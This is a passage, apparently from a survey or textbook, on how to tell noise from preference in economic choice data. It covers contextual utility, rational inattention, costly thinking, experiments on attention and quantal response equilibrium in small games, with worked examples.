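Each model has drawbacks. Under contextual utility, even an infinitely cautious person sometimes takes the gamble, because the ratio in this example cannot go above 0.5. At a precision of 5, she would take it 8% of the time. The model can also make choices less orderly across pairs of gambles. In Wilcox's example, someone who cares only about average prizes compares three gambles. C averages 162 with prizes from 0 to 200, D averages 160 with prizes from 100 to 300, and E averages 150 with prizes from 100 to 400. C has the highest average, yet she chooses D over E more reliably than C over E, because C and E together span a wider range of prizes than D and E. Wilcox counts this in the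 model's favour, since real choices show similar patterns. Apesteguia and Ballester object that contextual utility does not restore the right ordering when the gambles involve more than three possible prizes.

The random-parameter model needs an added tremble, because without one it gives zero probability to any choice of a gamble that is worse at every value of r. The model is also hard to extend to theories with more than one taste. Wilcox tried to combine random preferences with rank-dependent utility, in which people also distort probabilities. He found no straightforward way to cover all four sets of prizes in Orme and Hey's data, and left one out. Apesteguia and Ballester (2024) have since developed a version that covers risk and time preferences together.

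Neither repair predicts that people will take more care when more is at stake. With constant relative risk aversion, multiplying every prize by 100 leaves the choice probabilities unchanged in both models. Wilcox concludes that if contextual utility is right, experimenters who want more careful choices may gain little by raising all the prizes. Narrowing the range of prizes while keeping the difference between good and bad choices the same may work better.

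Wilcox also compared the models' predictions, using Orme and Hey's data on 80 people. He fitted each model to choices between gambles with prizes of £0, £10 and £20 or £0, £10 and £30, then used it to predict choices where the prizes were £10, £20 and £30. This was a hard test, because people chose the safer gamble 76% of the time in the first two sets but the riskier one 62% of the time in the third. Contextual utility predicted significantly better than ordinary logit and random preferences. Among these three noise models, changing the noise model improved the log-likelihood of the predictions by up to 113, while replacing expected utility with rank-dependent utility improved it by at most 21. Most research on risky choice had concentrated on finding replacements for expected utility.

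### Cognitive ability and risk aversion

Noise can also create a false link between risk aversion and other traits. Several experiments, including one with a representative sample of Germans and one with trainee truck drivers, found that people who scored lower on cognitive tests were more risk averse. But people with lower scores also make more errors, and these can be mistaken for risk aversion. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, tested this explanation with two lists of choices, designed so that errors would raise apparent risk aversion in one and lower it in the other.

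The study's 2013 working paper describes lists of ten rows, each offering a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. In the first list, the safer gamble always paid 30 or 50 Danish kroner, and the riskier one paid 5 kroner or an amount that rose from 60 in the first row to 220 in the last. In the second list, the safer gamble paid 25 or 45 kroner, and the riskier one paid 5 kroner or an amount that rose from 40 to 215. A person who makes no errors picks the safer gamble in the early rows and switches once to the riskier one. The number of safe choices measures her risk aversion.

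Someone with r = 0.25, about the average in the study, should make three safe choices in the first list and six in the second. Now suppose that in each row she has a probability e of choosing at random. If she would make k safe choices without errors, she will on average make

k(1 − e/2) + (10 − k)e/2 = k + (5 − k)e

Errors therefore pull the count towards five. With e = 0.4, she makes on average 3.8 safe choices in the first list and 5.6 in the second. She looks more cautious than an error-free person with the same tastes in the first list, and less cautious in the second.

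A random sample of Danish adults took part online, and each could win real money from one of their choices. They also had ten minutes to solve 20 puzzles by completing patterns of symbols. Andersson and colleagues dropped anyone who had picked the same side in every row, which left 1,756 people for the first list and 1,142 for the second, a year later. People who solved more puzzles made fewer safe choices in the first list (a correlation of −0.07) and more in the second (0.11). Among the 905 people who had done both, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.08. The correlations are weak, but the change of sign is hard to explain by taste, since the same people completed both lists.

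A habit of switching near the middle of any list would produce the same pattern. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments with such lists fit either explanation. Under either explanation, the number of safe choices would partly reflect how a person deals with the list rather than how she feels about risk.

They also fitted a contextual utility model to the choices of people who had completed both lists. When only r could depend on cognitive ability, r was 0.008 lower for each extra puzzle a person solved, a result on the edge of statistical significance. When the amount of noise could depend on ability too, the difference in r shrank to 0.004, with a standard error of the same size, while the link between ability and noise was strong. This estimate is still compatible with a modest relationship between ability and taste, such as an r that is 0.1 lower for a person who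 solved ten more puzzles. More agreeable people, and those more open to new experiences, were still more risk-averse after the model had allowed for differences in noise.

The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* also concluded, from a wider set of studies, that the apparent link between cognitive ability and risk preferences comes from tasks in which errors look like a particular attitude to risk. In the follow-up *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2020) recommend using lists whose biases roughly cancel out, together with a model in which some people's choices are noisier than others'.

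Telling noise from taste matters for policy. People with lower cognitive scores are less likely to own shares. If this is because they dislike risk more, encouraging them to invest could make them worse off, but if they avoid shares by mistake, financial education or simpler products might help.

### Using response times

An observer who sees only choices has to assume something about the distribution of the noise, as all these methods do. Suppose that gamble A seems better to a person than gamble B by 1 unit of utility on 70% of occasions, and B seems better by 4 units on the other 30%. She picks A 70% of the time, so a logit model fitted to her choices will assign A the higher utility. But the average of A's utility minus B's is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so on average she prefers B.

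*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can help to rule out such cases. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. In the example, the person might take one second to choose B, when she feels strongly, and three seconds to choose A. Her slow choices of A suggest that her preference for it may be weak.

Their condition compares how many choices of each kind she has made by any given time. Let F_A(t) be the share of her choices of A that take no longer than t, and define F_B(t) in the same way. Her choices reveal a preference for A over B if, for every t,

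P(A) F_A(t) ≥ P(B) F_B(t)

The condition means that, at every moment after seeing the question, she must be at least as likely to have already chosen A as to have already chosen B. The example fails this condition because after one second she has chosen B 30% of the time and has never chosen A. If A had seemed better by 2 on 70% of occasions and B by 1 on the rest, she would have chosen A more often and faster. The condition would then hold, and the average gap of 1.1 would indeed favour A. The condition can also hold when her choices of A are somewhat slower, if she picks A much more often than B.

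To prove this, let v be the utility gap on a given occasion, positive when A seems better. The noise averages zero, so the mean of v is her true preference. Assume that her response time depends only on the size of v and falls as that size grows. Choosing A within time t then means that v is above some threshold s, and choosing B within time t means that v is below −s. The condition therefore means that P(v > s) is at least P(v < −s) for every positive s. The mean of v is the integral of P(v > s) − P(v < −s) over all positive s, so it cannot be negative.

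Response times give more information if the noise is symmetric, because the median of v is then the true gap. If a person picks A within two seconds in exactly half of her choices between A and C, and picks B within three seconds in exactly half of her choices between B and C, then A's advantage over C must be larger than B's. She therefore prefers A to B, even if she has never chosen between them. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, an observer can predict how often she would choose A over B.

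Standard random utility models always produce data that meet the condition. So do standard drift-diffusion models from psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. In the simplest version, choosing either option takes equally long on average, and the condition only requires the person to choose A at least half the time. Response times are therefore most useful when the observer doubts these models.

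The method assumes that response times reflect strength of preference, in place of an assumption about noise. If a person tends to press the left-hand key quickly, or finds a sure sum easier to read than a gamble, her speed will partly reflect those things instead. Response times also cannot correct an error that she makes every time. Someone who always overestimates the chance of winning $10 may choose the gamble both quickly and often, and the method will then indicate that she prefers it.

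## Limited attention and costly thinking as sources of error

Working out which option is best takes time and effort. A shopper who spends an hour comparing two brands of rice may lose more in time than she gains from better rice. Some errors are therefore not worth the effort of avoiding, and a model of that effort can predict which errors a person will make and how often. The simplest such models reproduce the logit rule. Others also include what the person would have done without thinking, and an observer who leaves this out may infer the opposite of the person's actual preference.

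### Logit as the least committal guess

Suppose an observer knows how much each option is worth to a person and how well she does on average, but nothing else about how she chooses. Many patterns of choice give the same average. To pick one, the observer can use entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is:

H(P) = −Σₓ P(x) ln P(x)

Entropy is zero if the person always takes the same option and highest if she takes every option equally often. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1957 that when several distributions fit the known facts, one should use the distribution with the highest entropy, because any other requires an extra assumption.

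To find it, maximise H(P) while holding the average utility Σₓ P(x)u(x) fixed and making the probabilities sum to one. With a multiplier λ on the first constraint and μ on the second, setting the derivative with respect to P(x) to zero gives

−ln P(x) − 1 + λu(x) + μ = 0

so P(x) is a constant times exp(λu(x)). Making the probabilities sum to one fixes the constant, and the result is the logit rule. Entropy is strictly concave, so no other distribution does as well. The precision λ takes whatever value produces the known average.

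For example, take three options worth 2, 1 and 0, and a person who gets 1.5 on average. Three of the patterns that fit are:

| Pattern | Best | Middle | Worst | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never the middle option | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.56 |
| Never the worst option | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Logit with λ = 0.83 | 62% | 27% | 12% | 0.90 |

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use this result to justify logit choice as a model of the people from whom robots learn. They describe a satisficer as someone whose average reward falls short of the best by ε, show that a larger ε means a lower precision, and conclude that satisficing and logit choice are equivalent. This conclusion is too strong if satisficing has Simon's meaning. Someone who accepts anything worth at least 1, and is equally likely to come across either acceptable option first, follows the middle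 row of the table and never takes the worst option. An observer who knows only the average reward can use the entropy argument to decide what to assume, but the argument is no reason to think that people choose this way.

### Costly departures from a default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start from the person's effort instead of the observer's ignorance. Before thinking, the person would choose each option x with some default probability p₀(x), perhaps out of habit or because one option is at the top of the list. Thinking changes these probabilities, and larger changes take more effort.

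They derive the cost from three assumptions. The cost of making an event certain depends only on how probable it was, it is higher for less probable events, and doing the work in two stages costs the same as doing it in one. Only a logarithm meets all three, so making an event of probability p certain costs −(1/λ) ln p. Their physical analogy is a piston that squeezes a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box, which takes work proportional to −ln p. The person then chooses the probabilities p(x) that maximise

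Σₓ p(x)u(x) − (1/λ) Σₓ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The second sum is the relative entropy of p with respect to p₀. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. To solve the problem, define

q(x) = p₀(x) exp(λu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σₓ p₀(x) exp(λu(x))

Solving this for ln p₀(x) and substituting into the objective turns it into

(1/λ) ln Z − (1/λ) Σₓ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

The first term does not depend on p. The second reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. The person therefore does best by choosing each option with probability proportional to default × exp(precision × utility). At zero precision, she follows the default. If the defaults are equal, they cancel, which leaves plain logit.

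A plain logit model can therefore mislead an observer whenever the defaults are unequal. Suppose option B is better than option A by 1, the default weights are 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, and the precision is 1. After adjusting for value, the weights are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on A and 0.2 × e = 0.54 on B, so the person chooses B 0.54/1.34 = 40% of the time. An observer who assumes plain logit with the same precision will conclude that A is better by ln(0.8/0.54) = 0.39.

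In general, the observer's estimate of B's advantage is too low by ln(0.8/0.2)/λ, or 1.39/λ. The error shrinks as thinking gets cheaper:

| Precision | Share choosing B | B's advantage inferred from plain logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | −1.77 |
| 1 | 40% | −0.39 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.31 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.72 |

More choices of the same kind would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. She could correct the error if she could reverse the default, for instance by swapping the order of a list. With the reversed weights of 0.2 on A and 0.8 on B, the person would choose B 92% of the time. The log odds of B are −0.39 under the old default and 2.39 under the new one, and their average is 1, the true gap. But this works only if the new default exactly mirrors the old one and swapping the list changes nothing else.

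### Rational inattention

Ortega and Braun take the default as given. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, derive it from what the person believes before she looks into her options. She does not know the payoffs, but she knows how likely each combination of payoffs is. She can ask any questions before choosing, but κ is subtracted from her payoff for each unit by which she expects the answers to reduce the entropy of her beliefs. If she learns by asking yes-or-no questions, the amount subtracted is proportional to the number of questions she expects to ask. The economist Christopher Sims introduced this theory, which is called rational inattention.

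Learning something that would not affect her choice is a waste, so at the best strategy each action follows from just one state of belief. The cost of information then equals κ times the average relative entropy between her choice probabilities when the payoffs are v and her average choice probabilities across all payoffs. This is the same cost as before, with her own average behaviour as the default. If Pᵢ⁰ is how often she chooses option i on average, then she chooses it with probability

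Pᵢ(v) = Pᵢ⁰ exp(vᵢ/κ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ⁰ exp(vⱼ/κ)

when the payoffs are v. The precision λ is 1/κ. She picks the Pᵢ⁰ to maximise the average of κ ln Σⱼ Pⱼ⁰ exp(vⱼ/κ) over the payoffs she thinks possible.

Consider a commuter who values a train journey at ½ and a bus journey at 1 if the bus is fast and 0 if it is slow. She can check which it is today, and κ is ½, so her precision is 2. Plain logit with that precision predicts that she will take the bus on 73% of its fast days and 27% of its slow days, whatever she believed beforehand. Under rational inattention her beliefs matter a great deal:

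| Chance that the bus is fast | Takes the bus on average | When it is fast | When it is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 40% | 28% | 52% | 13% |
| 30% | 7% | 16% | 3% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the bus is fast on 30% of days, she takes it on only 16% of the days when it is the better choice. An observer who fitted a plain logit model to those days alone would infer that she values the train about 0.8 more than the bus. If the chance of a fast bus is below 27%, checking is not worth the effort and she always takes the train.

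Matějka and McKay also show that plain logit is correct when nothing distinguishes the options before the person starts to investigate, because all the Pᵢ⁰ are then equal and cancel. This might describe a choice between unfamiliar products in plain boxes, but it is a poor description of a choice between a brand someone has bought for years and a new one.

Rational inattention also handles the red-bus/blue-bus problem that affects plain logit. If the commuter knows that the two buses are always equally good, she treats them as one option. Painting some of the buses blue then leaves the share of journeys she makes by bus unchanged, though the theory does not determine how she divides them between the colours. This result depends on her knowing that the buses are equally good, and her choices also depend on how the buses' speeds are correlated. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, each bus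 is fast half the time and the train is worth ½. If one bus is fast whenever the other is slow, the commuter spends all her attention on finding out which is fast and never takes the train.

Duplicates can still matter if people have trouble finding out what the options are. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, separates the effort of identifying options from the effort of learning which one suits the circumstances. The default becomes φ(x)^η × p(x)^(1−η), where φ(x) is how often the person encounters an option of type x, p(x) is how often she chooses it on average, and η runs from 0 to 1. A second copy makes an option easier to come across, so it can raise that option's share. When η = 0, the formula is the same as Matějka and McKay's.

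### Ball-counting experiments

In any random utility model, adding an option to a menu cannot make an existing option more likely to be chosen. Under rational inattention it can, because the new option may give the person a reason to look more closely. Dean and Neligh (2018) tested this in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* with students who looked at a screen of 100 red and blue balls. In one experiment, either 49 or 51 of the balls were red, with equal probability. The students had no time limit and could have counted the balls, but most did not. They earned points that raised their chance of winning a cash prize, so that the value of a point would not depend on their attitude to risk.

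In one experiment, students chose between options whose payoffs depended on whether a screen showed 49 or 51 red balls. Option *a* always paid 50 points. Option *b* paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. With only these two options, students had little to gain from counting, and they chose *b* on 28.3% of the screens where it was the better option. The experimenters then added option *c*, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. This made counting worthwhile, and students who counted often discovered that *b* was best. Students now chose *b* on 55.6% of the screens with 51 red balls. Only 28 students took part, but the increase was significant at the 1% level. Neither random utility models nor models in which people see the screen with a fixed amount of noise can explain the increase.

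Another experiment varied the reward for correctly identifying the screen. As the reward rose from 5 points to 95, accuracy among 52 students rose from 67% to 75%. So people pay more attention when more is at stake, but the increase is far smaller than the entropy cost implies. Under that cost, the log odds of a correct answer are proportional to the reward, so accuracy of 67% for 5 points would mean accuracy above 99.99% for 95 points. The precision that fits the answers at 95 points is about a twelfth of the precision that fits them at 5. A model that holds precision fixed while the stakes change would have predicted these students' errors very badly.

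Averages can exaggerate this, because a group in which some people always count and others never do will respond weakly to rewards. But the pattern also appears within individuals. Dean and Neligh compared each student's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the entropy cost predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly faster.

The entropy cost failed in a different way when the number of red balls could vary more widely and students had to say whether it was above 50. Every mistake carries the same penalty, so the theory predicts equal accuracy whether there are 51 red balls or 60, but students did much better with 60. The entropy cost doesn't account for some things being harder to tell apart than others. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2023), the published version of the study, reports that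 a more general cost, which allows for both problems, fits the data best.

Other evidence suggests that people misjudge how much attention to give a task. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, measured what people would pay to make a task easier. People offered more when accuracy earned more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly understood their own costs of attention. Experience and feedback did not necessarily correct this. Howard (2024), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the benefit of saving that time for later moves. Strong players balanced the two, while weak players spent too long on their moves.

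### Estimating tastes and information costs together

Dean and Neligh set the payoffs, so only the cost of attention was unknown. Outside the laboratory, an observer usually has to estimate both the payoffs and that cost. If few workers accept a job, the others may dislike the work or may not think it worth finding out what it involves.

Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, shows what data can separate these explanations without assuming a particular distribution of tastes. The data must include one variable that changes the payoff but not the cost of information, such as the wage, and another that changes the cost of information but not the payoff, such as how clearly an advertisement describes the job. Both must be unrelated to people's tastes, and for some advertisements information must be free or nearly free. Where information is costly, the data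 must include a wage that some workers accept and others refuse. Where it is free, the range of wages must include every worker's reservation wage, the lowest wage that worker would accept.

The method measures how quickly acceptance rises with the wage. When information is free, the lowest wage people will accept varies only because their tastes differ, so the spread of these wages reveals how much a given difference in taste is worth in money. When information is costly, people learn less about how the job would suit them and rely more on what everyone can see, so the lowest wages they will accept are more similar. How much the spread narrows reveals the cost of information.

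Wang applied the model to job postings on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. The estimated information cost was close to zero for postings that explained both what to do and how much work there was. According to the model, workers accept a task 2.6% of the time at the estimated costs. Halving the costs would raise this to 8.9%, and eliminating them would raise it to 12.9%. Free information would also make workers less responsive to pay, lowering the elasticity of acceptance with respect to the wage from 0.29 to 0.04. An observer who assumed that workers were fully informed would mistake much of their reluctance for dislike of the tasks.

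Before they look into a task, Wang's workers have correct beliefs about how likely they are to enjoy it. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, also consider people whose beliefs may be wrong and are unknown to the observer. Their results do not require information to be nearly free for anyone. If observed characteristics vary enough, and some of them affect only one part of the model, the observer can still learn how these characteristics affect payoffs, beliefs and information costs. The observer can also recover the beliefs themselves if people do not differ in unobserved ways. Otherwise, this requires assuming that the beliefs are not too far from the truth.

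Engh's model has one extra unknown, η, which the arrival of a new product can reveal. If the new product does not change how often people encounter one existing product relative to another, the log odds between those two in any given circumstances should change by 1 − η times the change in their overall log odds. For example, if the overall log odds rise by 0.5 and the log odds in given circumstances rise by 0.3, η is 0.4.

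### Complexity that looks like an attitude to risk

In these models, the difficulty of a choice makes people choose more noisily or rely on a default. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) proposes that difficulty also produces much of what economists have taken for attitudes to risk. People typically overvalue small chances of winning a prize and undervalue large chances, and they seem to dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Prospect theory, the best-known alternative to expected utility, treats these patterns as part of how people evaluate risk.

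Oprea described each lottery as a hundred boxes of money. If ten boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, a person who opens one at random has a 10% chance of $25. Oprea also asked people to value a "mirror" of each lottery, which paid the average of all hundred boxes. The mirror of this lottery always pays $2.50, but the person has to do some arithmetic to see that. People made the same kinds of error with mirrors as with lotteries, often just as strongly. They behaved as if they were distorting probabilities and were averse to losses, even though mirrors involved no chance and no possible loss. Those who made these errors most with mirrors also tended to make them most with lotteries.

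If Oprea is right, someone who would pay $5 for the 10% chance may be guessing too close to the middle of the range because she is unsure what the chance is worth, not because she likes gambling. An adviser who assumed the $5 reflected her preferences would sell her bad bets.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) disputed this in a comment on the paper. They pointed out that about three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Those who answered every question correctly valued the mirrors much more accurately, but their valuations of the lotteries still followed the usual pattern. On this reading, many of the others had mistaken the mirrors for lotteries, so their answers reflected attitudes to risk after all. Oprea defended the original interpretation in a reply. These data cannot easily settle the disagreement, because excluding everyone who made a mistake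 also excludes the people most likely to find lotteries confusing. But if careful participants value mirrors correctly and still show the usual pattern with lotteries, difficulty with arithmetic alone cannot explain that pattern.

### Resource-rational analysis

In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turn the idea of costly thinking into a general method for psychology. The researcher describes the problem a person faces, the mental operations available to her and the cost of each operation. The researcher then predicts that she will use the procedure with the highest expected utility after subtracting the cost of running it. Researchers can use this method to analyse, for example, how people choose how far ahead to plan.

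Anchoring is another error that costly thinking can explain. People who estimate a number often start from one they have just heard and adjust it too little. Suppose a person's first guess is off by 32, each round of thought halves the error, and she values the effort of each round at 3 points. If she loses 1 point per unit of error, the first three rounds save her 16, 8 and 4 points. A fourth would save only 2, so she stops with an error of 4. If she loses 2 points per unit, she goes one round further and stops with an error of 2. An observer who didn't know that thinking takes effort might mistake the remaining error for a sincere belief. On this analysis, the error should shrink when accuracy is rewarded more and grow when time is short.

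An old objection is that finding the best way to use limited resources is harder than the original problem, so a person who could do it would not need to economise on thought. Ortega and Braun reply that she need not solve this harder problem. Someone who draws options at random, keeps the best so far and stops when her time runs out never reasons about her limits. With ten equally likely options, she has a 10% chance of finding the best one after one draw, 41% after five and 88% after twenty. Evolution or experience could also have shaped her habits of thought. The findings on chess and on willingness to pay for easier tasks suggest that such habits are often imperfect.

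The more serious objection for anyone inferring preferences is that a suitable cost can explain any behaviour. This is true for choices from a single menu, because whatever the utilities, a default proportional to P(x) exp(−λu(x)) reproduces the observed probabilities P(x) exactly. For the person who chose B 40% of the time with a precision of 1, a default of 99.6% on A explains her choices if B is better by 5, and a default of 99% on B explains them equally well if A is better by 5.

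Lieder and Griffiths answer that researchers should base the cost on what is known about time, memory and computation, rather than invent one to fit the behaviour they want to explain, and should revise it when its predictions fail. Dean and Neligh's experiments provide another answer, because some behaviour is inconsistent with any cost of information. Given what a person has learned, no other action should have a higher average payoff than the one she chose. And if she faces several problems, swapping the attention she gave to one with the attention she gave to another should not raise her total payoff. When Dean and Neligh varied the reward for a correct answer, the first condition required students to be right more often than wrong, and the second required that their accuracy not fall as the reward rose. They found no significant violation for 81% of the students, while 17% violated the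 second condition and 2% the first. They acknowledge that this was an undemanding test.

This check was possible only because the experimenters knew what each answer was worth to the students. An observer trying to discover someone's utilities cannot check her choices against them. If accuracy fell when the reward rose, the observer could conclude either that the person was allocating her attention badly or that she did not value the reward.

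## Noisy choice in games and quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other players do. If they make mistakes, a sensible player allows for those mistakes, and her own mistakes change what is best for them. An observer who wants to infer payoffs from play therefore needs a model of how each player chooses and what she expects the others to do.

### Nash equilibrium and a small game

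The usual starting point is Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. A strategy may be mixed, meaning the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. In the game below, Row picks Up or Down and, at the same time, Column picks Left or Right. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
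| Up | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

This is an asymmetric version of matching pennies. Whichever actions the players choose, one would have preferred to switch, so the only equilibrium is mixed. Let U be the probability of Up and L the probability of Left. Each player is willing to mix only if both of their actions have the same expected payoff. For Row, this requires 9L = 1 − L, so L is 10%. For Column, it requires 1 − U = U, so U is 50%.

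Each player's frequencies thus depend on the other player's payoffs. If Row's prize at Up-Left rose from 9 to 90, Row would still play Up half the time, and Column would play Left about 1% of the time.

### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced exact best replies with noisy ones. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player responds noisily to expected payoffs and holds correct beliefs about how noisily the others play. With the logit rule, player i chooses action a with probability

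pᵢ(a) = exp(λūᵢ(a, p)) / Σ_b exp(λūᵢ(b, p))

where ūᵢ(a, p) is the average payoff from a when the others play with the probabilities in p. The probabilities appear on both sides, so an equilibrium is a fixed point, a set of probabilities that the formula turns into itself. One always exists, because the formula maps probabilities continuously into probabilities and Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a fixed point.

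In the small game, the two conditions are

ln(U/(1 − U)) = λ[9L − (1 − L)]

ln(L/(1 − L)) = λ[(1 − U) − U]

At a precision of 1, the solution is U = 89% and L = 31%. If Column plays Left 31.3% of the time, Row's expected payoff is 2.82 from Up and 0.69 from Down. With this gap of 2.13, Row plays Up 89.4% of the time. Column's expected payoff is then 0.79 higher from Right than from Left, so Column plays Left 31.3% of the time, which matches the starting assumption.

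The table gives the equilibrium for other precisions. Its last two columns come into use below.

| Precision | Up | Left | Row's prize if the observer assumes Nash | Log-likelihood of 89 Up and 31 Left in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1.0 | −138.6 |
| 0.5 | 83% | 42% | 1.4 | −100.4 |
| 1 | 89% | 31% | 2.2 | −96.6 |
| 2 | 86% | 19% | 4.2 | −101.0 |
| 5 | 70% | 12% | 7.5 | −119.9 |
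| 10 | 61% | 10% | 8.6 | −132.3 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 50% | 10% | 9.0 | −148.0 |

Row plays Up most often when both players are moderately precise. When both are very noisy, Row's choices barely respond to the prize. When both are very precise, Column avoids Left so reliably that Row rarely has a chance to win it. In between, Column still plays Left often enough to make Up much better, and Row is precise enough to choose Up more often as a result. Noise can therefore move behaviour well away from both Nash play and coin tossing, which would not happen if random errors were simply added to the Nash equilibrium.

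### Finding the equilibrium and the precision

One obvious way to solve the equations is to guess one player's frequency, calculate the other player's response, and repeat. This works at a precision of 1. If the first guess is a 50% chance of Up, successive rounds give 98%, 85%, 91% and then 89%. At a precision of 2, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the numbers never settle.

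A safer method starts at a precision of zero, where everyone chooses at random, and raises the precision in small steps, using each solution to find the next. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, recommends this path-following method and warns strongly against repeated substitution. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that, except in special cases, this path of logit QRE leads to a single Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes, which is useful in games that have several.

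An analyst who knows the payoffs can estimate the precision by maximum likelihood, calculating the equilibrium for each candidate value. If Row plays Up in 89 of 100 rounds and Column plays Left in 31, the log-likelihood in the table peaks near a precision of 1.

Solving for an equilibrium at every step is slow, and Turocy puts the practical limit at about 100 strategies in total. A faster method calculates each action's average payoff from the observed frequencies, then fits an ordinary logit model as if each player were choosing from a fixed set of options. Turocy tested both methods on 100 simulated data sets of 50 rounds, with a true precision of 1.5. The estimates averaged 1.50 when the equilibrium was solved at every step and 1.35 with the faster method, which gave the lower estimate in 86% of cases. Both methods' estimates varied widely, with standard deviations of nearly 0.8.

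The two methods can also give opposite estimates. Turocy used data from an experiment by Jack Ochs on a version of the small game in which Row's prize is 4. In the last four rounds, people played Up 45.5% of the time and Left 28.5%. The full method estimated an almost infinite precision, because the logit equilibrium closest to these frequencies was the Nash equilibrium of 50% and 20%. The shortcut estimated zero, because both groups chose the worse action more often than the better one, given how the other side was playing. When the model fits badly, the estimated precision may depend more on the method than on the players' behaviour.

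### Reading the payoffs backwards

Suppose an observer sees Row play Up 89% of the time and Column play Left 31% of the time, but does not know that Row's prize is 9. If she assumes Nash equilibrium, she will infer that Column's play makes Row indifferent, so the prize must be (1 − L)/L, or about 2.2. She will also infer that Row's play makes Column indifferent, so Column's win at Down-Left must be worth U/(1 − U), or about 8.4, times as much as the win at Up-Right, although the two are in fact equal.

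The observer's estimate of Row's prize, (1 − L)/L, contains little information about Row. In a logit equilibrium, it equals exp(λ(2U − 1)), which depends on Column's precision, λ, and on how often Row plays Up, U. At a precision of 1, the estimate cannot exceed e, or about 2.72, even if the true prize is a million.

An observer who assumes logit QRE can do better if she knows Column's payoffs and believes that both players have the same precision. Column's choices give λ = ln(0.687/0.313)/(2 × 0.894 − 1) = 1. Putting this into Row's equation gives a prize of 9. This estimate depends on both assumptions. For example, if Row were twice as precise as Column, the same frequencies would imply a prize of 5.6.

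### How people play

Real players of this game are less extreme. The appendix to *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) includes an experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber in which Row's prizes were 90 and 10 cents and Column's were 10 cents each. This is the small game with ten cents as the unit. Averaged over six groups of 12 Caltech students, Row chose Up 64% of the time and Column chose Left 23% of the time. When two groups played with a prize of 40 cents instead of 90, Up fell to 55%. Nash equilibrium predicts 50% for Up in both cases. QRE correctly predicts that Up becomes more common as Row's prize rises, but it overstates the effect, since any precision that makes Left as rare as 23% puts Up well above 64%.

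The QRE observer's advantage nearly disappears with these real frequencies. She would infer that Row's large prize is worth 4.0 times the small one if she assumed logit QRE with a common precision, and 3.4 times if she assumed Nash. The large prize was actually 9 times the small one (90 cents versus 10 cents), so people either valued it at less than nine times as much or did not play as either model assumes.

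Those players played the game many times, whereas *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports on games that people played only once. Fifty economics students at the University of Virginia, 25 in each role, played three versions of matching pennies for money. In each cell, one player earned 80 cents and the other 40, except that the row player's payoff in the top-left cell changed between versions.

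| Row's payoff at Top-Left | Top: Nash | Top: observed | Left: Nash | Left: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Nash equilibrium predicts choices well in the symmetric game but predicts Row's choices very poorly in the others. An observer who assumed equilibrium play in the 320-cent game would conclude that Column cared 24 times as much about winning at Bottom-Left as at Top-Right.

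Logit QRE gets the direction right, but a single precision does not fit this game either. Top was better for Row by only 11 cents on average, given that Column played Left 16% of the time, yet 24 of the 25 Row players chose it. Right was better for Column by 37 cents, but only 84% chose it. If beliefs were correct, Row would need about six times Column's precision. But correct beliefs are hard to justify in a game that nobody has played before. A simpler explanation is that the Row players did not foresee how often Column would choose Right. If they thought Left and Right were equally likely, Top looked better by 120 cents.

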